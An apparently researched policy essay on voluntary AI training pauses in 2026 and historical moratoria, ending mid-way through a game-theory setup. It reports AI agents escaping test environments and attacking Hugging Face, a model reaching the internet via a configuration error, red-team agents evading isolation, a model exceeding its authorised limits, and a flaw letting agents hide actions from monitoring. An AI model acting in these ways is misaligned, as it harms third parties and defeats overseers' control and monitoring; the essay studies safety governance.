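In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause under certain conditions. The policy was an early example of the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul eight months later. It assigns models to safety levels, an idea Anthropic borrowed from the biosafety rules of American laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, explains that a model at the second level can give instructions for making biological weapons, but neither reliably nor in more detail than a web search. A model at the third level could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such weapons.

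Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards allowed for, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Ordinary commercial competition was not a reason to loosen these limits. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its limits after consulting governments.

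The policy had a small test in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests, a decision he called "painful", according to Infobae. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and Anthropic released it a few days late.

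Anthropic rewrote the policy, effective 24 February 2026, and dropped its central promise. The company no longer commits to pausing when its safeguards are inadequate if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe the safeguards it plans to build, and Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. Outsiders therefore learn more about Anthropic's models than under the 2023 policy, but they can no longer hold the company to a rule for when it must pause.

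Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to study the most advanced models.

Amodei led Anthropic both when it made its pause pledge in 2023 and when it dropped it, so a change of leadership played no part. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so their existence cannot by itself explain the decision to drop the pledge. Amodei's strategy was a "race to the top", his term for one company's good practices pushing others to adopt them. Other companies published safety frameworks, but no federal law followed requiring them all to stop at the same point.

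The new condition still commits a company to pause when a long lead makes pausing easier, but lets it continue in a close race, when it has the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic also has to judge the size of its own lead, which is hard when competitors keep their best models secret.

### What companies may do if a rival goes ahead

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, so that it could work out further safeguards. But the April 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. The newsletter The Rundown AI cites this clause as one reason why restraint is harder to sustain across competing laboratories than at one company.

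OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. If OpenAI keeps to these conditions, a reckless competitor could lead it to lower its safeguards, but not to the competitor's level.

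Google DeepMind used looser wording in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would protect society only if all relevant developers took similar measures. It also said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. Google could rely on this wording if a competitor did less than Google, even if that competitor had released nothing dangerous.

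OpenAI and Google have thus made their restraint depend partly on their competitors' restraint, while Anthropic's depends on how far ahead it is. Each company decides for itself whether its condition has been met. OpenAI's condition is the easiest for outsiders to check because a release is a public event, but it doesn't cover what happens inside a laboratory before a release. The incidents that led to the pauses of 2026 happened during internal training and testing. In its statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

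### OpenAI slows down in August

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for OpenAI's nonprofit to control the company.

Later that month, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition calling for a mechanism to slow AI development, as The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. They wanted the companies to slow down together, which no single employer could arrange. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote soon afterwards that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Altman told his staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate the pace of its development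 with other laboratories, but that some might refuse.

Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research tasks that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided task by task what could resume. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested the delay might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing work on a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

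OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it to make successful behaviour more likely. This follows pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. OpenAI did not say that it had stopped pretraining. At publication, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra tasks could not resume until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

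OpenAI also told its safety, security and research teams to pause a model's activity whenever monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they could not show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This could be more useful than a two-week pause because the company can stop a model's activity without waiting for a public scandal.

The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although in its post it named the attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent. It restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after finding that the model might be at the Critical level.

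Anthropic, by contrast, said on 14 August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August it disclosed that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, since Anthropic had paused particular environments and not the models themselves, but the first alone would have given readers the wrong impression.

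### The September pause and the shelved release

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the training run and then paused other training, evaluation and tool-using work with its most capable models. It announced the wider pause several days later.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, says the company responded by strengthening containment and moving training into offline environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the post as saying that OpenAI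 resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

In OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman cite the September pause as an example of a safety decision that put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Brockman separately said that OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint after the Hugging Face attack, so that the engineers could work on security (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

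On 28 September, during that month's pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what OpenAI had authorised it to do. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) calls this a control problem rather than a product-quality problem, because more training data or customer feedback cannot be relied on to fix it. A company that shelves a release can still use the model internally.

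### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and security before it started. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, although it had kept updating its best existing models in the preceding months.

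Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei thinks other companies would find problems on a similar scale.

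Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Lotz reports that Amodei calls the wait experimental and a small first step. The wait does not limit how capable a model may be.

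| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length and outcome | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Hugging Face attack; Astra's cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, customer products | Two weeks; training resumed | No outside confirmation of the pause announced |
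| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, August 2026 | Same as above | One planned run | Smaller runs to test the safeguards | Still on hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August | No outside confirmation announced |
| Anthropic, disclosed 31 August 2026 | Concern over security incidents in cyber tests | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Other training and releases | Several weeks for the training environments | Mainly Anthropic's own account |
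| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of the most capable models | Customer products | 11 days; training resumed | METR and Redwood Research found flaws in a separate review but had not verified the fixes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September 2026 | Model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits | Public release planned for October | Sale of existing models | Open-ended when reported | Outsiders can see whether it is on sale, but not how OpenAI uses it |
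| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model; general release of new advanced models | Safety work and existing products | At least six weeks; pretraining due in January at the earliest | Embedded evaluators with limited access |
| Anthropic's waiting period, announced 30 November 2026 | Completion of any model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to improve later ones | Other uses of the model | 14 days each time | Embedded evaluators with limited access |

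### What a pause costs

OpenAI said in August that its new security measures had come at "great cost" and had delayed research. Monitoring alone uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million. A company of OpenAI's size can easily afford that, but the lost time matters more because a competitor can use it to catch up.

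Amodei says that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest competitor, a six-week delay could halve its lead. The same delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the American lead over China. OpenAI lost far less ground from its 11-day delay, unless the repairs also slowed later work.

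These are upper estimates because they assume that nobody at the company does useful work on the next model during the pause. Anthropic's staff are improving the training data and environments for that model, and some of this work would have been necessary anyway. But the company can lose more than time if customers switch to a competitor during the delay and don't come back.

Competitors kept launching products. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training. Google must have trained it well before OpenAI paused, so Google would have had the model even without the pause. But Anthropic is delaying its next model while Google has a new generation to sell, even if access to Argon was restricted at first.

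Amodei announced Anthropic's delay 11 days after the company listed on the stock market. By then, or very shortly afterwards, its value had settled at around $1.3 trillion, down from about $2 trillion on the first day. American shares in general had also fallen sharply, so it would be wrong to blame the delay for the drop. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged "costly delays" in launching models both internally and commercially.

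The new shareholders can sell if they think Anthropic is holding back too much. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may weigh its stated mission against their returns, which gives its directors some legal room to accept a delay. The listing could make its statements about pauses slightly more reliable, because a listed company that misleads investors about something as important as its next product risks lawsuits and action by the financial regulator. But this applies only to what Anthropic chooses to say and doesn't oblige it to pause.

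### How much restraint the pauses show

As close competitors preparing for stock-market listings, OpenAI and Anthropic had a strong reason to keep training, and neither faced a legal order to stop. Fortune described the pauses as a shift for an industry that had spent years racing to release better models. OpenAI slowed down in August, while Anthropic was saying that it did not need to slow down itself. Two months after OpenAI resumed training, Anthropic postponed its next model. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's.

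OpenAI's August pause also suggests that a written pledge can have some effect. The company had said it would pause if a model reached the Critical level, and it slowed work on Astra when it thought a model might have reached that level. Anthropic, by contrast, gave up its pledge in February but delayed a model in November without having promised to. Lotz describes Anthropic as at the forefront of AI development, so the delay fits the February policy, under which a company with a lead can wait. The delay does not show what Anthropic would do if it fell behind.

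The pauses also led to security fixes. OpenAI's agents found ways out of its research systems that its engineers had not known about, and the company closed them before resuming training. If it had kept training on the old systems, a more capable model might have found the same flaws first.

The completed training pauses lasted days or weeks, in an industry where companies measure their leads in months. They were also narrow. In August OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to prepare for the large run it had put on hold. In a series of posts on 14 September, Altman wrote that setting a pace did not mean stopping, and that progress would continue to be rapid but should be slower than it could be (Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026)). Amodei likewise says his plan does not mean halting training.

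Some of the companies' actions also served their commercial interests. An AI company has to stop its agents from breaking into other companies' computers, if only to avoid lawsuits and criminal investigations, and it cannot safely continue training in an environment it knows is insecure. Anthropic's new clusters protect its model weights and research secrets from theft as well as protecting the public. Fortune observed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety. Pausing may therefore have been a smaller sacrifice than the lost training time suggests.

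The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Not For Private Gain, a long-standing critic of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, objects that OpenAI's employees chose how quickly to restart training and evaluation after only partial repairs. It points out that the state Attorneys General who approved the restructuring had obtained commitments about such decisions, which remain under the control of OpenAI's nonprofit. The Attorneys General could therefore ask how OpenAI reached its decision, which is more outside authority than most voluntary pauses have involved. The group's argument concerns who should answer for the decision and does not prove that OpenAI resumed too early.

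Outsiders have even less chance of confirming that a training run has stopped. They can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, but a data centre looks the same from the street whether its computers are training a model or serving customers. The public learned of the August pause from OpenAI's own account, and of the wider September pause only after it had begun.

Independent evaluators could provide better evidence. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside specialists, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would report incidents and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks, and considers this arrangement the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. OpenAI said it would do the same.

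METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review that OpenAI allowed. One serious weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

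Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the promise of access but thinks it has not fully held up in practice. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and letting outsiders see everything is expensive and inconvenient. If he is right, evaluators may be able to confirm that a company follows its procedures, but not that it has shown them every training run.

Anthropic's delay is the best evidence of voluntary restraint among these pauses, because no incident forced it and the company expects it to last longest. But it began only in November, and Amodei set the new start for January at the earliest. The delay will be stronger evidence if Anthropic keeps to it after a competitor releases a clearly better model. The September pause is weaker evidence because OpenAI had just discovered that its containment did not work.

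### Amodei's case for a law

Amodei does not think voluntary pauses are enough. In September he proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, then coordinate their standards and pace within democratic countries, and that governments seek cooperation with authoritarian states. Anthropic could take only the first step alone. He said some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

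Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), is about legislation. He still calls a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. But he also writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants a law because one company's example cannot bind the competitors that would otherwise gain from its caution.

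The law would have five parts: risk assessments, independent testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block training, internal use, or commercial release. The law would go much further than the voluntary accord Amodei had signed at the White House in September.

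OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind. They propose capability thresholds that a company could pass only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and would begin by asking whether people can still reliably monitor the model (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). OpenAI plans to publish its own perplexity results, although competitors could learn from them. The company concedes that its standards would still involve some judgement, in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

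Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's proposal but doubts that risk reports and tests would restrain a company that treated them as a formality. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant developer, including those in China, took part. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, but his arguments about AI's benefits and the possibility of building it safely still would.

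Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This promise is broader than the pledge the company dropped in February, since it has no exception for competitors. It is also much vaguer, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, while the 2023 policy tied a pause to particular capabilities and safeguards. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei does not explain how the leaders would find out they were wrong.

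## What separated the pauses that lasted from those that ended

The table compares 21 restraints by states, scientists and companies. It leaves out calls for restraint that the people addressed never adopted, such as the 2023 letter on AI, and promises that stopped no particular activity. It also leaves out restraints that began in 2025 or later and have not ended. Russia, China, Britain and Pakistan have nuclear test moratoria too, but these are so closely tied to the American and Indian ones that counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence.

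| Who held back from what | Legal form | Did rivals join? | Could outsiders see a breach? | New leader? | How long | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Soviet Union, Britain: nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Leaders' statements | Yes, except France | Not small underground tests | Yes, in the US | 2 years 10 months | Khrushchev resumed |
| Soviet Union: nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Leader's statement | No | Mostly | No | Nearly 19 months | Gorbachev resumed after American tests |
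| US: nuclear tests, from 1992 | Statute to 1998, then presidential policy | Yes, China from 1996 | Not very small tests | Six times | 34 years | Continuing |
| France: nuclear tests, 1992–95 | President's decision | US and Russia, not China | Mostly | Yes | 3 years 5 months | Chirac resumed |
| India: nuclear tests, from 1998 | Government statement | Yes, Pakistan | Not very small tests | Twice | 28 years | Continuing |
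| Russia: intermediate-range missiles, 2019–25 | President's statement | No | Large deployments | No | 6 years 6 months | Putin ended it after American deployments |
| US: biological weapons, from 1969 | Presidential order, treaty from 1975 | On paper, but the Soviet Union cheated | Rarely | Repeatedly, once before the treaty | 57 years | Continuing under the treaty |
| Soviet Union: anti-satellite weapons, from 1983 | Leader's statement | US from 1985 | Yes | Twice | At least 5 years | Outlasted the American missile |
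| US: anti-satellite tests, 1985–88 | Annual statute | Yes | Yes | No | About 3 years | Lapsed with the missile programme |
| US: destructive anti-satellite missile tests, from 2022 | Presidential policy | Allies only | Yes | Yes | Over 4 years | Continuing |
| US: landmines outside Korea, 2014–20 | Presidential policy | Not Russia or China | Partly | Yes | About 5 years | Trump cancelled it |
| US: the same ban, 2022–25 | Presidential policy | Not Russia or China | Partly | Yes | 3 years 5 months | Trump cancelled it |
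| US: landmine exports, 1992–2014 | Renewed statute | Not a condition | Partly | Three times | 22 years | Legal force unclear since |
| Biologists: recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Open letter | Apparently all | Rarely | No | 7 months | Safety rules replaced it |
| Flu researchers: H5N1 transmission, 2012–13 | Open letter | Both main groups | Rarely | No | 1 year | Signatories ended it |
| US: gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | Funding policy | Not a condition | Through grant records | Yes | 3 years 2 months | A review replaced it |
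| US: trials of edited embryos, from 2015 | Annual statute | Not a condition | Official applications only | Three times | 11 years | Continuing |
| OpenAI: all military uses, to 2024 | Company policy | Some had similar rules | Rarely | No | To January 2024 | OpenAI narrowed it |
| Google: AI for weapons and surveillance, 2018–25 | Company policy | Some had similar rules | Rarely | No | Over 6 years | Google dropped it |
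| Anthropic: training beyond its safeguards, 2023–26 | Company policy | Others promised less | Rarely | No | 2 years 5 months | Anthropic narrowed it |
| OpenAI: training of its best models, 2026 | Company decision | No | No | No | 2 weeks, then 11 days | OpenAI resumed |

### How often a successor or a rival ended a restraint

Twelve of the 21 restraints met at least one change of government. Successors cancelled three of them: the French test pause and the two American landmine bans. Chirac in 1995 and Trump in 2020 gave reasons mainly about their own forces. Hegseth, in 2025, was the only one who clearly pointed to rivals, citing the larger enemy forces that American troops might face. Trump's order to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" will be a second such case if a test follows. Reagan's return to making chemical weapons, which is not in the table, was an earlier one.

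Competition ended five restraints while the leaders who had promised them were still in charge. Gorbachev and Putin each ended theirs after the United States went ahead with the activity they were refraining from. Khrushchev's case fits less well because his main rivals were not testing when he resumed nuclear tests, though his tests then ended the American pause. Google and Anthropic cited competition in general, not a specific act by a rival.

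The remaining six endings had other causes. Rules or government conditions replaced the three biology pauses, and the 1985 law lapsed once there was no missile to test. OpenAI reworded one policy and twice resumed training after adding safeguards.

Successors' record of keeping restraints looks even better when measured per change of government. The twelve restraints went through 23 changes of government, excluding the years in which a treaty banned biological weapons, and only three of those changes led to a cancellation, about one in eight. Restraints also often survived provocations by rivals. France's first nuclear test did not end the 1958 pause, the Solwind test did not end the Soviet anti-satellite moratorium, and the United States did not resume nuclear testing after China's test in 1993 or India's in 1998.

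These numbers are very small, and the cases are not a random sample. Nine of the twelve restraints that met a new government were American, and the two landmine bans were really one policy. Even in a random sample of twelve, three cancellations would be compatible with a true cancellation rate anywhere from about 5 to 57 per cent.

### Why most successors keep the promise

Political scientists have asked the same question about alliances, where there are many more cases. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied whether countries were more likely to break off a bilateral alliance before its scheduled end when a new leader relied on different groups of supporters than the last. Between 1919 and 2001, such handovers made an early break more likely in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies.

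In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) also examined UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. Democracies were again steadier than non-democracies on votes and sanctions. On trade, a new leader with different supporters made policy change more likely in both. They argue that the ways democracies choose leaders and make policy give a new leader fewer reasons and opportunities to change course. The opportunities depend partly on veto players, the people or bodies whose consent a change requires.

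The table is compatible with this research, even though all three cancellations happened in democracies and two Soviet leaders in a row kept Andropov's promise. Chernenko and Gorbachev rose through the same party leadership as Andropov, so the groups behind the policy hardly changed. Chirac and Trump reversed decisions that earlier presidents had made alone, so no veto players could block them.

A leader may also keep a promise because breaking it would lose him support at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models a related idea with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each side chooses how far to cooperate and cannot observe the other perfectly. In this model, once foreign governments catch a leader cheating, they refuse to cooperate with him for as long as he stays in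 office. His citizens therefore gain by removing him, unless doing so would harm them too much.

This mathematical argument is not evidence about moratoria, but it helps explain two of the cases. Biden's landmine ban required nothing of other governments, so Trump lost no foreign cooperation by cancelling it. An Indian prime minister who tested a nuclear weapon would risk the country's civilian nuclear trade, whichever party he led.

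Bohmelt (2019), in *International Treaty Ratification and Leader Turnover*, expects a country to become less likely to ratify a treaty when the leader who supported it is replaced by one with different supporters. George W. Bush opposed the CTBT but kept Clinton's moratorium, which suggests that the same need not hold for voluntary restraint.

### Law, reciprocity and verification

None of the successors who cancelled a restraint had to overturn a statute. Three of the twelve restraints were in a statute when the government first changed, and all three survived. This is weak evidence that statutes protect restraints, because if three cancellations were distributed at random among the twelve, none would affect those three restraints nearly 40 per cent of the time.

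The 1985 ban on anti-satellite tests is better evidence than the count, because it stopped tests that a sitting president wanted. The American nuclear test moratorium is counterevidence, because its legal ban ended after less than six years and the moratorium has lasted another 28.

Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology, doubts that legal form matters much in war. In a chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, he argues that fear of retaliation deters countries from breaking a ban, while a treaty mainly gives them a common rule to coordinate on. In the Second World War, neither Japan nor Germany used gas against an enemy that could retaliate in kind, but Japan used chemical weapons against China, which had none, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers.

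The paired anti-satellite restraints of the 1980s were reciprocal in much the same way, since a Soviet test would have freed the Americans to test too. But the 1958 pause in nuclear testing was also reciprocal, and it collapsed within three years. Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and no successor has gone back to them. Scharre's argument may be weaker for tests than for gas, because a gas attack in reply kills the first attacker's own people, while a nuclear test in reply only reduces the advantage of the country that tested first. Khrushchev was willing to accept that loss.

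Scharre also finds that complete bans do better than complicated rules about use, because everyone can recognise a rule such as "no gas". American landmine policy, with its exception for Korea, fits this finding well, but the satellite pledge has lasted despite its many gaps.

Cold War diplomacy offers further evidence that verification matters. Besides the 1958 test pause, McDonnell studied one failure and one success. In July 1955, Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each superpower would have let the other fly over its territory, but the Soviets rejected it within two weeks. Between 1964 and 1966, the superpowers successfully reached an understanding on nuclear weapons in NATO. The Soviets accepted American-controlled weapons on allied territory, and the United States gave up plans for a nuclear-armed fleet with crews from several NATO countries. Nobody could have built such a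 fleet in secret. The understanding opened the way to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

McDonnell concludes that nuclear cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders think in years or decades, and cheating is hard to hide. The NATO understanding met all three conditions, so it cannot show whether the third alone would have been enough. Gorbachev's pause suggests that it would not, since the pause ended even though there were American instruments near his test site.

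Restraint can also last without verification. American policy on biological weapons held even after Reagan's officials became convinced that the Soviets were cheating. Verification seems to matter most when secret cheating would give one side an advantage that the other could not otherwise offset. American officials feared this about nuclear tests in 1961, but not about biological weapons in 1969. Demands for intrusive inspections can also prevent an agreement, so McDonnell advises negotiators to ask for enough access to catch cheating in time, but not so much that inspection becomes espionage.

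### Substitutes and slow restarts

Having a substitute for the paused activity helped some pauses last. The clearest example is nuclear stockpile stewardship, which substitutes for explosive testing. Missile defence tests played a similar role for the satellite pledge.

A government may also break a moratorium to develop a substitute for testing. Chirac wanted test data partly for computer simulation, and after six tests he stopped for good. That substitute explains why France's second halt lasted when its first did not. But India has not tested for 28 years, even though it has only a handful of tests to feed into any simulation. The 1985 law also held, although the Air Force had no other way to finish developing its missile.

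Steps that make resumption slow help a pause last, because they give opponents time to object and a leader time to lose interest or leave office. Closing the Pine Bluff plant, for example, would have slowed any return to producing germ weapons. Trump ordered nuclear tests in October 2025, but no explosion had taken place a year later, whereas his new landmine rules took effect the day Hegseth signed them. France had kept its Pacific test site available, and Chirac's first test came 12 weeks after he announced that testing would resume.

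The satellite pledge has no such protection, because the United States already owns suitable interceptors, but it has lasted. Accepting a slow restart is also risky, as Kennedy found in 1961, when the Soviets had secretly prepared to resume testing and the Americans had not. A government that fears the same may refuse to dismantle anything, or may keep a site partly ready, as Clinton did.

### Whether states only give up what they no longer want

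Of the six conditions, the low value of what a state gives up explains the most cases, including Trump's different treatment of landmines and the satellite pledge. A sceptic could go further and argue that voluntary restraint never involves a sacrifice, because states promise to give up only what they no longer want.

Scholars have long disagreed about whether treaties change what states do. According to Duck of Minerva's *Domestic Politics, Climate Change, and International Ambition*, the political scientist Jana von Stein argued that treaties merely record what states were already prepared to do. Beth Simmons suggested that states would hardly spend so much time and energy negotiating treaties if they did nothing more. Von Stein's argument applies more strongly to moratoria, because a leader can declare one with little time or effort.

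Four restraints in the table fit the objection well: American biological weapons, the satellite pledge, landmine exports and the Soviet anti-satellite moratorium. At least six do not, because people who had the means and a strong reason to continue stopped anyway. These are both Cold War test pauses, the 1985 law, India's moratorium, the 1974 DNA pause and OpenAI's training pauses. The American test moratorium partly fits, since most agencies wanted more tests in early 1993 but struggled to justify them.

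Most of the restraints that involved a sacrifice were short, however. Five of those six lasted between 11 days and about three years. Only India's has lasted for decades, and access to nuclear trade gives India a separate reason to keep it. The objection is therefore wrong that states and companies never hold back from something they want, but it is nearly right about how long they do so.

### Technologies that nobody pursued

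In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas answers the same objection with a much wider history, including weapons that states considered but never built, or began and abandoned. Between 31 and 38 states at least seriously considered developing nuclear weapons, and most never built one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

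According to Maas, states have dropped weapons for different reasons. Often they judged the weapon impractical, too expensive or redundant. In other cases the main cause was infighting or diplomatic bargaining, and in a few it was real concern about risks, treaty commitments or public opinion. Maas thinks people misread these cases in hindsight by assuming that the weapon could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it.

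Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many need much more analysis. Most are decisions not to build something, made without a public promise, so they provide little evidence about whether a successor would keep such a promise. He finds that states held back more easily when development was long and uncertain and offered no profitable uses along the way, when one institution controlled the technology, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these features are weak or missing in AI.

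*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The delay is a good argument against the inevitability of new technology, but nobody was deliberately holding back, so it isn't an example of restraint.

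The research group AI Impacts, which published Grace's essay, has since looked for cases through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which counts only those where someone expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists various weapons, including landmines, only as plausible cases that the group has not investigated.

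Rick Korzekwa concluded in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that social norms restrained people most strongly when enforceable rules backed them. Regulators were cautious because they would take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. Norms without rules could be fragile. Climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering for decades, until the editor of a major journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold.

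Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Vaccine trials on infected volunteers might have saved society billions or even trillions of dollars during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it isn't clear that a drug company would have earned much of that. The weapons cases are stronger evidence of temptation, because Air Force officers in 1985 and Soviet weapons designers in 1986 said exactly what they were losing.

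His account of nuclear power also suggests that restraint can reduce the value of what people give up. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost of plants by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned more slowly how to build them cheaply, and nuclear power remained uncompetitive in many places. Similarly, the 1985 law kept the Air Force from finishing its anti-satellite missile, which the administration cancelled in 1988. The cancellation alone would suggest that the Americans had stopped testing a weapon they did not want.

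## Whether rivals could keep to a pause on frontier AI

A pause on frontier AI would have to hold between companies competing for the same customers and between governments that suspect each other of cheating. If each side chose only once whether to pause or race, it would do best by racing. When the sides face that choice repeatedly, pausing can become the better option if they can detect cheating soon enough.

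### How long a breach can stay hidden

Suppose that two rivals decide every month whether to hold back or race. If one cheats, the other notices only after some months, and from then on both race for good. Five quantities matter:

- R is what each party gets in a month when both hold back.
- T is what a party gets in a month when it races and its rival holds back.
- P is what each party gets in a month when both race.
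- δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, is how much a party values a payoff next month compared with the same payoff now.
- k is the detection lag in months.

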